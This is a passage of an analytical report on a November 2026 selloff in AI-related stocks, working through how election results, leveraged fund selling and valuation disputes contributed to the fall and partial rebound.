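Voters in dozens of towns also decided on data centers directly. Remsburg put the number of local measures nationwide at 41. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the votes took place in ten states, and nearly all went in favor of restrictions. Opponents of data centers commonly object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, in 18 communities. Fortune reported in an early count, which Remsburg relayed, that at least 14 of the 18 had passed bans or other restrictions. In Trenton, 80% voted for a ban aimed at a planned Amazon campus of 18 buildings. Wilmington held four referendums on rezoning land for a data center, and about 80% voted no in each.

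Margins of four to one are hard to explain by national feeling about the president. But towns that vote on a data center are usually those where residents have already organized against it, so the near-sweep overstates national opposition. Exit polls are better evidence of what the wider public thinks. Keith Parker, a strategist at the bank UBS, said they showed that most voters opposed new data centers in their own communities. Candidates had noticed this opposition. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling his opponent, Jon Husted, the "face of data centers", and beat him.

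### What towns, states and Congress can change

A vote affects a company's share price if it changes how much cash the company will earn or when. Local governments have the most direct control over data centers because they zone land and issue building permits. If Trenton bans data centers, Amazon can still build in another county, so it loses mainly time and whatever it has spent on the Trenton site.

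States have more influence over cost. State regulators approve electricity rates, and in Texas and Ohio the governor appoints those regulators. Democrats took both governorships. In Texas, one of the country's largest data center markets, Gina Hinojosa beat three-term governor Greg Abbott.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on power lines and generators for a new data center and recovers $100 million of that each year. If it spreads the cost over a million households, each pays $100 more a year, the kind of increase opponents fear. If regulators make the data center pay the full $100 million, the households pay nothing extra, but the neocloud in the earlier example would earn $1.1 billion a year from its $10 billion data center instead of $1.2 billion. After $700 million of interest, its shareholders would have $400 million instead of $500 million, a fifth less.

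Many states also exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Where the tax is 6%, ending the exemption would add $60 million to the price of every $1 billion of chips. A governor normally needs the legislature to change tax law, so ending the exemption would probably take longer than changing electricity rates.

Congress has little control over any particular site. Remsburg expected the Democrats to hold hearings and stall the permitting reforms that the industry wants. They can also block the president's nominees. New restrictions are much harder to pass, because a Senate minority can filibuster most bills, and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, four more than the Democrats won. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 30 Republican representatives would have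 to join the Democrats. Donald Trump, a strong supporter of the AI industry, told the New York Times that he looked forward to working with the Democrats, and at almost the same time posted a picture of a red hat with the word "VETO" on it.

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics concluded that the size of the victory changed little for policy in the near term. His conclusion is convincing for federal law, but it doesn't apply to decisions by regulators and zoning boards in Ohio and Texas, which the president can't veto.

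Yardeni had worried about a different effect of a Democratic Congress, that fights over spending and the debt ceiling could lead to long government shutdowns and push up government bond yields, which would lower share prices. Yields fell on November 4, so higher yields cannot explain that day's losses.

### What a delay would cost

Remsburg expected data center construction to become slower and more expensive, but not to stop. To put a price on the slower part, an investor discounts future cash. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today. If every future payment arrives *k* years late, the value of the whole stream falls by the same proportion:

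loss = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.1ᵏ

A delay of one year costs 9.1% of the value, and two years cost 17.4%. The formula also works backward, and gives the delay that would account for a fall of *d*:

*k* = −ln(1 − *d*) ÷ ln 1.1

The last two rows of the table come from Laidley's *AI Stock Selloff Gains Steam on Election Fallout* (2026) and Patterson's article. Both articles also cover the steep fall of November 5.

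| Share or index | Fall | Delay with the same effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort Systems, morning of November 4 | more than 17% | about 2 years | Remsburg |
| Vistra, morning of November 4 | 15% | 1.7 years | Remsburg |
| CoreWeave, November 4 | 9.9% | 1.1 years | Kiplinger |
| Applied Digital, November 4 | 6.7% | 9 months | Kiplinger |
| Nvidia, November 4 | 3.2% | 4 months | Kiplinger |
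| Nasdaq Composite, November 5 | 5.5% | 7 months | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Sandisk, month to November 5 | 50% | 7.3 years | Laidley |

The delays for November 4 look believable at first, since a fight over permits or electricity rates can easily last a year. But the formula postpones all of a company's income, including income from data centers that already run. The research firm Bernstein estimated before the election that 55% of planned data center projects faced political risk. Take a company that owes half its value to projects it has not yet built, and suppose 55% of those open a year late:

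0.5 × 0.55 × 9.1% = 2.5%

With a two-year delay, the loss is 4.8%. By this measure, Nvidia's fall on November 4 was about the right size, but investors in Vistra and Comfort Systems must also have feared canceled projects or lower profits.

Debt and early spending can make a delay much more expensive. Imagine a project with future income worth $12 billion today and costs of $10 billion, which leaves $2 billion for the owner. If income and costs both move back a year, the owner's $2 billion shrinks by 9%. If the owner has already paid the $10 billion, only the income moves:

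12 ÷ 1.1 − 10 = $0.9 billion

The owner loses 55%, and a second year of delay would wipe out the rest. A neocloud that has borrowed to buy chips but has nowhere to plug them in is in roughly this position. So CoreWeave's 9.9% loss doesn't require a long delay at every one of its sites.

Delayed income is a poor explanation for the larger losses. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite, many of which have nothing to do with data centers, would all have to receive their income seven months late to justify a 5.5% fall. Sandisk's income would have to arrive more than seven years late to justify the halving of its share price, which happened over a month that began four weeks before the vote.

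### How much the politics mattered

David Sekera, Morningstar's chief US market strategist, said panicked investors feared new restrictions from Democratic governors in the states where data centers were growing fastest. Parker also expected state regulation to have the biggest near-term effect. The trading on November 4 supports their views. Nine of 11 sectors rose that day, but investors sold shares in companies that depend on new data centers, and it is hard to think of other news that would have hit CoreWeave, Vistra and Comfort Systems together.

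Politics could also add to October's financing troubles. SB Energy was still waiting to sell shares in its planned data center in Ohio, which had the most ballot measures of any state and had just elected a Democratic governor. Any dispute over permits or power would delay the company's first revenue from the project, and lenders and shareholders would want a higher return for that risk.

Data centers were probably also blamed for market and election losses that had other causes. AI shares had been weak for weeks, and Alphabet and Amazon had disappointed investors before the election. Bernstein itself added that economic incentives might eventually outweigh political opposition. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war with Iran for the Republican losses, and Trump conceded that high gasoline prices had played a part. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute therefore seems to have exaggerated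 when he called the midterms "more like a referendum on AI than a referendum on Trump".

Remsburg pointed to new business as a sign that building would continue. On election day the pipeline company Energy Transfer committed $1.6 billion to a new gas pipeline, and its chief executive announced a 10-year contract to supply a hyperscaler. Both decisions came before the results, so although they show strong demand for power, they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to the vote. Remsburg's colleagues had also been recommending the gas pipeline theme to subscribers for nearly two years.

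On balance, the vote was a setback for data centers in particular places, and the falls of November 4 are a fair measure of it. The timing makes the vote a less convincing explanation for the fall in the whole market. By the close on Wednesday, investors knew who had won Congress, Texas and Ohio, and they had heard about the votes in Trenton and Wilmington, but the Nasdaq still closed up 1.4%. The 5.5% fall came on Thursday. Patterson argues that investors needed the extra day to digest the results, which is possible for 41 local measures but less likely for the governorship of Texas. She also said some of Thursday's sellers may have been forced to sell.

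## Forced selling on November 5

The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on Thursday, November 5, losing 1,421.52 points to close at 24,315. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% to 7,353.73 and the Dow fell 3.4%, more than it had gained on Wednesday. The companies in the Nasdaq-100 lost $2.5 trillion of market value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

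Patterson had suggested that some of Thursday's sellers were forced to sell. An investor who has to repay a lender may sell shares regardless of what they think of the company. If such sales caused most of the fall, the fall is weak evidence of what AI shares were worth.

### From chip shares to the whole market

Most of the fall in chip and neocloud shares came early. Conlon, Leask and colleagues (2026) reported for CNBC, in *Nasdaq plummets into correction territory, Dow slides more than 1,000 points*, that a fund holding chip shares was already down 11% by about 11:15 a.m. Shares of companies selling everyday goods were then up more than 1%, and energy and utility shares were also rising. By the close, all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 had fallen.

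The table compares CNBC's morning figures with those in Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), published at 2:11 p.m., and with the closing figures.

| Index or share | About 11:15 a.m. | 2:11 p.m. | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −4.9% | – | −5.5% |
| Nasdaq-100 | – | −5.9% | −6.4% |
| S&P 500 | −3.2% | – | −4.4% |
| Dow | −2.1% | – | −3.4% |
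| Nvidia | −9% | −9% | −9.3% |
| AMD | – | −15% | −17% |
| Microsoft | – | −2% | −3.6% |
| Nebius (neocloud) | −17% | −15% | −15% |
| CoreWeave (neocloud) | −14% | −12% | −10% |

CoreWeave and Nebius recovered slightly after the morning, while the Dow's loss grew by more than half. Later in the day, investors sold shares that have little to do with data centers. JPMorgan and Boeing each fell 4% (Almazora, 2026, *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections*).

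Funds that need to cut their holdings quickly often sell whatever is easiest to sell, which would produce this pattern. Worry about the whole economy would also produce it. Tim Holland, chief investment officer at the investment firm Orion, called AI capital spending the biggest economic tailwind of the past three years. Bond prices favor the second explanation. Investors bought US government bonds that day, pushing the 10-year yield to its lowest since September 9. If investors had generally been scrambling for cash, they would probably have sold bonds too.

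The VIX, an index of the price swings that traders expect in the S&P 500 over the next 30 days, rose 69.66% to 28.18. It had therefore stood at about 16.6 on Wednesday. The VIX is a yearly figure, and dividing it by the square root of the roughly 252 trading days in a year turns it into a typical daily move:

16.6 ÷ √252 ≈ 1.05%

The S&P 500's fall was about four times the size of a normal daily move, as estimated on Wednesday. But Adam Turnquist of the brokerage LPL Financial told Reuters that volatility had not reached the extremes that have historically marked the end of a selloff.

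Two ETFs broke their volume records in a single session, according to *Eric Balchunas Calls It a "Five Alarm Fire" Sell-Off* (Lange, 2026). Large traders turn to such funds first in a panic because one order covers the shares of many companies. The record volume shows that they were in a hurry, but not whether anyone forced them to sell.

### How losses make a fund sell

A fund with $100 million of its own money that borrows $200 million can hold $300 million of shares, which is a leverage of three. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $270 million. The fund still owes $200 million, so it has $70 million of its own left, and its leverage has risen to almost 3.9. To return to a leverage of three, it can hold only $210 million of shares, so it has to sell $60 million.

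The same steps work for any fund. Call its own money *E*, its leverage *L* and the return on its shares *r*:

shares after the move = *LE*(1 + *r*)

own money after the move = *E*(1 + *Lr*)

shares it can hold at the old leverage = *LE*(1 + *Lr*)

trade = *LE*(1 + *Lr*) − *LE*(1 + *r*) = *L*(*L* − 1) × *r* × *E*

For the fund above, that is 6 × (−10%) × $100 million, a sale of $60 million. At two times leverage the sale would be $20 million, and a fund without debt would not have to sell anything.

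Even if a fund is willing to keep its higher leverage for a while, its lender may not allow it. Hedge funds usually borrow from a prime broker, a bank division that lends them money and holds their shares as collateral. Suppose the broker requires the fund's own money to cover at least 30% of the value of its shares, and the fall in prices reduces that coverage from 33% to 26%. The broker then makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral. To meet it, the fund can add $11 million of cash or sell about $37 million of shares. If it does neither in time, the broker can sell the shares itself.

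Risk limits can also force a fund to sell, even if it has no lender. Many funds hold fewer shares when prices swing more, so that a bad day costs them about the same amount. A fund that sized its holdings in inverse proportion to the VIX would have cut them by 41% on November 5 (1 − 1 ÷ 1.6966), even if it had lost nothing. Few funds react that fast, but most would also have cut their holdings.

One fund's sales rarely move the market much, but sales by many funds that own the same shares can. If the first round of sales pushes prices down another 2%, the fund in the example must sell a further $8.4 million (6 × 2% × $70 million), and the selling soon stops. If so many funds are selling that prices drop another 10%, it must sell $42 million more. Losses in other markets can also start the selling, because a fund that loses money on Brazilian or French bonds may sell Nvidia shares to reduce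 its risk. Other funds that own Nvidia then lose money.

### Leveraged ETFs at the end of the day

A leveraged ETF has to apply the same formula every day. Its daily trade is *L*(*L* − 1) times the index's return times the fund's assets. A triple-leveraged fund with $10 billion of assets starts the day with $30 billion of exposure. If the index falls 10%, the exposure shrinks to $27 billion and the assets to $7 billion. The fund needs $21 billion of exposure for the next day, so it must sell $6 billion, usually near the close.

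Funds that bet against an index also sell when it falls. For a fund that aims for minus three times the daily return, *L*(*L* − 1) is 12. With $1 billion of assets, it would have to sell $1.2 billion after a 10% fall, because it must increase its bet in line with its gains.

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 12% on November 5. A $10 billion triple-leveraged ETF on an index that fell that far would have had to sell $7.2 billion. But leveraged ETFs can't have been the main cause of the drop, because chip shares had already lost about 11% by late morning, hours before these funds do most of their trading. Their own selling can have caused little more than the last percentage point, plus whatever part of the earlier decline came from other traders selling in anticipation.

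New investment can also offset these sales. When someone puts $1 billion into a triple-leveraged fund, the fund buys $3 billion of exposure. The $10 billion fund that must sell $6 billion after a 10% fall therefore needs only $2 billion of new money to avoid selling. EconoTimes' *SOXL Draws $2.7 Billion as Traders Seek Leveraged Chip Exposure* (2026) reported that individual investors in South Korea bought a net $1.85 billion of SOXL, a triple-leveraged chip fund, between October 20 and November 19. That is about $80 million per trading day, enough for about $240 million of exposure. In the week to November 20, SOXL took in about $2.7 billion from all investors, enough for roughly $8 billion of exposure. These purchases supported chip shares at the time but made the automatic sales in the next fall larger.

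### What hedge funds had lost by the end of October

Hedge funds had begun cutting their positions well before the vote. In five trading days they sold as many AI shares as they had bought, net, since the start of 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates*. Morgan Stanley told clients that stock-picking funds had closed positions in October faster than at any time in more than a decade, and that over 40% of them were flat or down for the year, International Business Times reported.

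Most of the results below come from Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses*. A multistrategy fund divides its money among many trading teams, which is supposed to protect it when one market falls.

| Fund | Type | October | Year through October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Aligned Research Advisors (VARA) | AI shares | −33% | positive |
| Arini | Corporate debt | worse than −12% | – |
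| Whale Rock, main fund | Shares | about −8% | – |
| D1, stock portfolio | Shares | −4.4% | – |
| Balyasny | Multistrategy | −3.4% | −2.7% |
| ExodusPoint | Multistrategy | −2.4% | +1.6% |
| Millennium | Multistrategy | −2.3% | +5.7% |
| DE Shaw, Composite | Multistrategy | +0.7% | +16% |
| Citadel, Wellington | Multistrategy | +1.7% | +15.3% |
| Quantedge | Quantitative | +7.2% | +60% |

VARA's loss was more than twice the chip index's 15% fall that month. The fund was still up for the year, according to Nishant Kumar, who covers hedge funds for Bloomberg. *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes him as saying that in 16 years he had never seen so many kinds of fund fail together.

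Losses of only 2% or 3% at large multistrategy funds led to sales, because these funds promise steady returns and quickly withdraw money from traders who lose it. A manager who has to return money must sell at the going price, even without debt. Millennium was taking back more than $1.5 billion from two outside managers, Troluce and Axebrook. Walleye Capital was returning some of its investors' money after its worst month since March 2020. Engineers Gate, a firm with about $4 billion, was closing most of a business that combined human and computer stock picking, and cutting all but five of its portfolio managers.

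One widely reported loss does not belong to this episode. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, lost 67% in July, as Duprey (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month*, made clear in an article that appeared only on December 2. The other figures agree. The fund was up 439% for the year in early July and 88.5% at the end of September, which means that it lost about 65% in between:

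1 − 1.885 ÷ 5.39 ≈ 65%

In a letter to investors on November 24, Aschenbrenner wrote that the fund had sold about half of its listed shares in late July to stop relying on loans from prime brokers. Early reports had suggested that it sold more. A fund that no longer relied on such loans was unlikely to face a margin call in November, although its July losses show how quickly such a call can ruin a leveraged investor.

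### Who sold on November 5

The best numbers for early November also come from Morgan Stanley, which sees its clients' positions because it is one of the largest prime brokers. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade* reported that the net leverage of US funds that bet both for and against shares fell five percentage points to 42% in a single session, presumably on November 5. Net leverage is the value of the shares a fund owns, minus the value of those it has bet against, divided by its own money.

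Falling prices lower this ratio even if nobody trades. If a fund has $100 of its own money and net holdings of $47, and all its positions fall 4.4%, as the S&P 500 did, it loses about $2.07. That leaves net holdings of $44.93 and $97.93 of its own money, a ratio of 45.9%. To get down to 42%, the fund has to sell $3.80 of the shares it owns or add the same amount to its bets against other shares. Prices would then account for about one of the five points and trading for the other four. If, as is likely, the fund's favorite shares fell further than the ones it was betting against, prices account for more.

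These were large sales for one day, but the arithmetic of leverage didn't require them. For a fund with net leverage of 47%, *L*(*L* − 1) is negative:

0.47 × (0.47 − 1) × (−4.4%) × $100 ≈ +$1.10

To keep its net leverage steady, such a fund would have had to buy shares. Most of the US sellers in Morgan Stanley's data were therefore probably obeying risk limits or acting on their own fears. Lenders also look at gross leverage, which adds long and short bets together, and it too shows little sign of general distress. In Asia, gross leverage among such funds fell three points to 124%, close to its April 2025 low. Asia-based managers lost an average of only 1.5% in a week when the region's shares fell more than 5%.

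Averages can hide a few funds in serious trouble. Hedgeweek's *Asia hedge funds hit by AI selloff* reported margin calls and forced liquidations at leveraged funds in Asia, where shares in Tokyo and Seoul fell 6% after the US rout. This is direct evidence of forced selling, but it covers Asian funds and does not show how much they sold in New York.

Funds that reduce risk can also support prices. A fund that bets against a share borrows it and sells it, then must buy it back to close the bet. In Asia, multistrategy, macro and quantitative funds, the most likely to use a lot of leverage, were closing such bets in the first week of November, while traditional stock pickers led the selling.

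Morgan Stanley's longer series suggests that stock pickers had made most of their cuts in exposure before the election. Their exposure fell about 9% between June and the end of October, and the value of their positions was down 10.7% by the end of the first week of November. This comparison assumes that the two figures measure the same thing, and part of the decline came from falling prices rather than selling.

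Michael Ball, a Bloomberg strategist quoted by Thoelcke, called Thursday's opening "a sucker punch" because investors had been rebuilding positions on Wednesday while trading volume was falling. Funds that had bought back in during Wednesday's rally had new losses within minutes on Thursday.

Individual investors, who had bought during earlier falls, also held back from buying for most of the day. With less than an hour left, they had sold a net $338 million of individual shares, and more than $100 million of purchases in the last 10 minutes helped cut that to $151 million. International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026) took these figures from the research firm Vanda. These net sales were tiny compared with the $2.5 trillion loss of market value. The lack of the usual buying, rather than the sales, hurt prices because it left hedge funds with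 fewer people to sell to.

### Squeezed funds or cheaper companies

Thoelcke concluded on November 11 that the evidence pointed mostly to funds unwinding their positions. The opposing view is that investors revalued the companies. Ted Parkhill, founder of Incline Investment Management, told The Straits Times that the market was "moving from the promise of AI to the price of AI."

Investors had some new information on Thursday. Qualcomm's shares fell after weak results in smartphone chips, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of data center projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale. They also distinguished between companies. The advertising technology company AppLovin rose more than 30% on strong results, and Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, gained 6.7%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026). Alphabet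 and Amazon lost only 2.2% each.

Credit markets moved in the same direction. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default, and five-year insurance on CoreWeave's debt rose to a record 1,267.9 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. It cost about $1.27 million a year to insure $10 million. If a lender would recover 40% of its money after a default, that premium only covers the expected loss when the chance of default is

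12.68% ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 21% a year

The true figure is lower, since sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk. Still, a fund that sells CoreWeave's shares to meet a margin call does not directly raise the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt. But credit funds such as Arini were also losing money, so some forced trading may have affected that cost too.

The size of the chip makers' losses is harder to justify. UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the data center capacity planned in the US for 2028 at risk. Imagine a chip maker that would otherwise earn $1 billion every year, which is worth $10 billion at a discount rate of 10%. Losing 30% of its 2028 income would cost it

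0.3 ÷ 1.1² ≈ $0.25 billion

or 2.5% of its value. To justify a 12% fall, the 30% shortfall would have to last about six years, and longer for a company that also sells abroad. Investors had known the election results for a day and a half, and nothing they learned on Thursday pointed to a six-year slump in construction.

Yet the shares may already have been too expensive. Even after Thursday's losses, Sandisk was up more than 250% for the year and Micron nearly 140%, Laidley reported. Morningstar's David Sekera, who blamed the day's selling on panic, also thought shares of companies profiting from temporary hardware shortages had further to fall.

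### How much of the fall came back

If forced selling alone had driven prices down, investors with cash should have bought at the lower prices and reversed most of the fall. Friday's trading made little early progress toward that. The table combines Thursday's losses with closing figures from AP's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026).

| Index or share | November 5 | November 6 | Part of Thursday's loss recovered |
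|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −1,421.52 points | +264.43 points | 19% |
| S&P 500 | −334.89 points | +23.13 points | 7% |
| Dow | −1,833.06 points | −237.33 points | none |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | +2.8% | 27% |
| CoreWeave | −10% | +6.3% | 57% |

The Nasdaq finished Friday at 24,579.42 and the S&P 500 at 7,376.86. Some of the gains came from company news. IREN jumped 20% after good results and two new contracts, and the chip equipment maker Lam Research rose 8.2% after announcing plans to buy back up to $25 billion of its shares. Employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, far more than the 59,000 economists expected. The jobs report eased worries about the economy but also made an interest rate increase more likely. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points as Tech Stocks Rebound* put the Nasdaq's loss for the week at 3.4%.

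The following week's trading fit the squeeze theory better. By November 12 the Nasdaq had climbed to 25,366, regaining about 74% of Thursday's loss in five sessions, which is close to the rebound expected after forced selling.

However, Ball thought the rebound was mechanical too. He said investors who had bet on further falls were "getting squeezed out of shorts" and had to buy shares back. Such forced buying is no better a guide to a company's value than selling to meet margin calls. Investors who sell in a fright and return a few days later also produce the same fall and rebound as forced sellers, and the data on leverage suggest that frightened sellers outnumbered forced ones.

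The rebound also stopped well short of the October high, with the Nasdaq still 8.1% below it on November 12, compared with 6.7% on the evening before the rout. Forced selling and panic selling are therefore a good explanation for most of what happened on November 5, but they don't explain October's losses well, because the market had not recovered those after a month.

The reversal test becomes unreliable after that, because bad news about Nvidia and Anthropic's share sale started to move prices. Hedge funds, the investors best placed to buy bargains, were also staying out. They lost more than 3% in the week to November 20, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025*. On November 23, Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff* described them as hesitant to rebuild their positions. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds turn bearish on momentum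 stocks as AI selloff deepens* reported that, for the first time since April 2025, they had turned bearish on balance on shares with strong recent gains. Buyers of SOXL were adding leverage while hedge funds were paying off their loans.

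## Anthony Bozza's warning and the dispute over what AI shares were worth

On November 5, the day the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, the hedge fund manager Anthony Bozza warned about AI shares at a Morgan Stanley conference in Miami. Bozza is a value investor, someone who estimates how much cash a business will earn for its owners over the years and buys its shares only if they cost clearly less than that cash is worth today. He and Bill Jackson founded Lakewood Capital Management in New York in January 2007. It managed about $3.1 billion in February 2024, according to Insider Monkey's *Anthony T. Bozza Bio, Returns, AUM, Net Worth*.

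Lakewood also bets against shares, so it can gain when prices fall. Its largest listed holding in early 2024 was the health insurer Cigna, and its filings have shown large positions in the bank Citigroup and the insurer Elevance. If the fund still held shares like these in November 2026, a fall in AI shares would have improved its results relative to its competitors', even if it had not bet against AI.

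### The bet against cannabis shares

Bozza had given a similar warning before. On October 29, 2018, at the Robin Hood Investors Conference in New York, he presented betting against cannabis shares as his best idea. According to Wolinsky's notes in *Anthony Bozza Short Weed*, he called the talk "Dazed and Confused" and opened it with a figure from the dot-com boom. In March 2000, 271 companies with market values of at least $1 billion had enterprise values (market value plus debt minus cash) of more than ten times their yearly revenue.

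Ten times revenue is a high price for a company. If the company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, a buyer earns 1% a year on the purchase price, and revenue has to grow tenfold at the same margin before the buyer earns 10%.

Bozza was right about cannabis, though not immediately. In the spring of 2019, six months after his talk, shares of Canopy Growth, one of the largest Canadian producers, were higher, so anyone who had bet against them was losing money. Over five years, Canopy and its competitor Tilray each lost more than 90% of their value. Legal cannabis sales in Canada grew strongly over the same period, but that didn't protect people who had paid too much for the shares.

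One correct call is weak evidence of Bozza's skill, since people tend to remember the warnings that came true. It is better evidence of his method, which is to compare the price of a fashionable group of shares with prices that came before earlier crashes.

### Reasons to think the shares were still expensive

Howard Marks, co-chair of the investment firm Oaktree Capital Management, doubted that anyone could value some AI companies at all. Value investors commonly estimate a company's earnings five years ahead, and Marks questioned whether they can do so reliably for a business such as Anthropic, because the technology changes so quickly. Duprey (2026) reported in *Billionaire Howard Marks Has a Warning for AI Investors* that Marks said this on Bloomberg Television on November 2, three days before the rout. Marks also welcomed the growing skepticism and said there was "no reward in the investment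 business for hyperactivity."

His doubt also applies to sellers, because an investor who can't estimate what Anthropic will earn can't show that it is overpriced. In a February memo, Marks had recommended moderate, carefully chosen investments in AI. Oaktree is best known for buying the debt of troubled companies, so it would find more to buy if the boom ended badly.

Duprey added his own example of how a share can fall in price yet become more expensive relative to expected earnings. In it, a share costs $100 and investors expect the company to earn $5 per share in five years, so they are paying 20 times those earnings. If the price drops 20% to $80 and investors cut their estimate by 40% to $3, the share costs 26.7 times expected earnings. A share becomes cheaper by this measure only if its price drops by a larger percentage than the earnings estimate.

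Skanda Amarnath, an economist at the research group Employ America, said AI capital spending would probably not cool gradually: "It's on or off." He put spending on technology hardware, software and industrial equipment at close to 8% of US economic output, and thought housing or any other sector would struggle to make up for a drop quickly. Thoelcke (2026) quoted him the morning after the rout in *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished*. The 8% includes a lot of ordinary software and machinery, so it overstates how much spending would disappear in an AI slump. Amarnath still called the period a boom.

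Michael Burry and Steve Eisman, who both became famous for betting against US mortgages before 2008, disagreed about the main risk to AI shares. Burry worried that chips wear out or become obsolete faster than their owners assume. Eisman thought the weak point was OpenAI and Anthropic, whose failure would bring down the companies that serve them, according to IBTimes UK's *'If OpenAI Fails, We'll Have a Massive Correction'* (2026), published on the day of the Nasdaq's October record.

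By late November Eisman had figures to support his view. OpenAI accounted for more than half of Oracle's $600 billion of contracted future sales, and Oracle's shares were almost 70% below their high. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Steve Eisman on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement and AI Market Risk* (2026), a summary of his podcast, reported that five customers owed 70% of the money Nvidia was waiting to collect. The Oracle figure is more worrying because OpenAI was losing money and needed investors in order to pay Oracle, while a few customers can safely owe Nvidia a lot of money if they are as rich as Microsoft.

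Burry stood to gain from falling prices, at least for a while. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 his fund bought more than $1 billion of put options on Nvidia and the software company Palantir. These contracts gain value when the share price falls. Weeks later he deregistered the fund and stopped managing other people's money.

According to HedgeFundAlpha's *VINY 2026*, Cole Smead said at a 2026 conference that patient investors had done well and enthusiastic ones badly over more than a century of investment booms. The usual reason is that high profits attract new capacity until there is too much of it. Smead, who runs the value investing firm Smead Capital Management, was also promoting an alternative, since his talk was advertised as showing how to profit from the mania.

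### Reasons to buy

The optimists' best evidence was profit growth. Second-quarter earnings of S&P 500 companies grew 47.4%, the most since 2021, according to research by Exante cited in FinTech Global's *Why the AI trade splintered beneath a steady market*. In July the index traded at 19.7 times expected earnings, down from 20.6 times a month earlier, because analysts had raised their forecasts by about 4% while the index had hardly moved. However, a construction boom raises chip makers' reported profits before anyone knows whether the data centers will be profitable.

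Jim Cramer, a CNBC host who had recommended Nvidia for years, said on his program that the stock traded at less than 12 times next year's earnings and would prove a bargain. A year earlier it had traded at about 27 times expected earnings, according to Chase. The ratio fell mostly because analysts had roughly doubled their earnings forecasts. On the morning of November 6, even after a 20.8% fall in a month, Nvidia's shares were 1.8% above where they had started the year.

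Cramer's bargain therefore depends on those forecasts. If Nvidia earned 56% less than analysts expected, a buyer at 12 times would turn out to have paid 27 times after all. Amarnath's switch can be put into the same terms. Suppose the shares deserve 20 times forecast earnings if AI spending continues, and a third of that if it stops. A buyer at 12 times breaks even when the chance *p* of a stop satisfies

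20 × (1 − *p*) + 6.67 × *p* = 12, so *p* = 60%

Anyone who thought a stop was less likely than that had reason to buy. Both the 20 and the third are guesses, but they show that Cramer and Amarnath could agree on every fact about Nvidia and still disagree about whether to own it.

Other optimists thought customers were only postponing orders. A panelist on CNBC's *Fast Money* said on November 5 that most people believed demand was "getting pushed down the line." At a discount rate of 10%, Nvidia's income would have to arrive about 2.4 years late to justify a 20.8% fall. If orders were delayed by only a year or so, investors had either overreacted or paid too much in October.

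Amazon's order book supports the optimists. The Philippine Star reported that in the summer customers had already reserved a significant part of the cloud capacity planned for 2028, as well as for 2027. But these reservations are only as reliable as the customers who made them, so Eisman's worry about OpenAI and Anthropic applies here too.

Timna Tanners, who covers metals and mining for Wells Fargo, took a middle position. She thought companies would find it hard to change the spending already under way, so the real test would come in 2028. Until then, investors had to decide whether strong earnings in 2027 would be normal or temporarily inflated.

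Many of those who recommended buying also had money at stake. Fund managers at a conference in Queenstown, New Zealand, recommended Nvidia and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML during the selloff, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund managers back Nvidia, Disney and ASML*, and managers usually own what they present. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose fund had lost two-thirds of its value in one month, stood by his bet on AI in a 167-page letter, but he also named one big chip company that AI might undo, Duprey reported.

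Morgan Stanley, which hosted Bozza's talk, earns fees when clients trade and when companies sell shares. Twelve days after the talk, it recommended that clients move fully into riskier assets and forecast that the S&P 500 would rise more than 15% by the end of 2027, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes' *מקסימום חשיפה* (2026). The bank expected the AI boom to spread to other parts of the market. The index lost 3.7% three days later, though that drop is little evidence against a forecast for the end of 2027.

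By the last week of November, some investors no longer debated AI shares as a group. *Steve Eisman Says "Stock Picking Is Back"* (Lange, 2026) reports that Eisman said AI was "no longer one trade" and that picking individual shares mattered again. The money manager Josh Brown preferred the biggest technology companies to chip makers. The "Magnificent Seven", which include Nvidia and the hyperscalers, traded at 18.8 times expected earnings, their lowest multiple since late 2018, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Halftime Report* (2026). On the same program, Rick Rieder of the asset manager BlackRock warned that the market's rebound did not mean the risks had passed, because trade policy, chip development and data center construction remained uncertain.

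### Comparisons with the dot-com bust

The Nasdaq Composite lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not return to its old high until 2015. Its fall of about 18% by November 20, 2026, was small by comparison. Cramer rejected the parallel because investors in 2000 had bid up "hundreds of worthless companies." Bozza's count of 271 expensive companies gives Cramer some support, although not all of them were worthless. *Hedge Fund Investor Says Today's AI Boom Is 'Nothing'* (Richmond, 2026) reported that in June the hedge fund manager Gavin Baker had called the AI boom "a gentle sine wave" compared with 1999.

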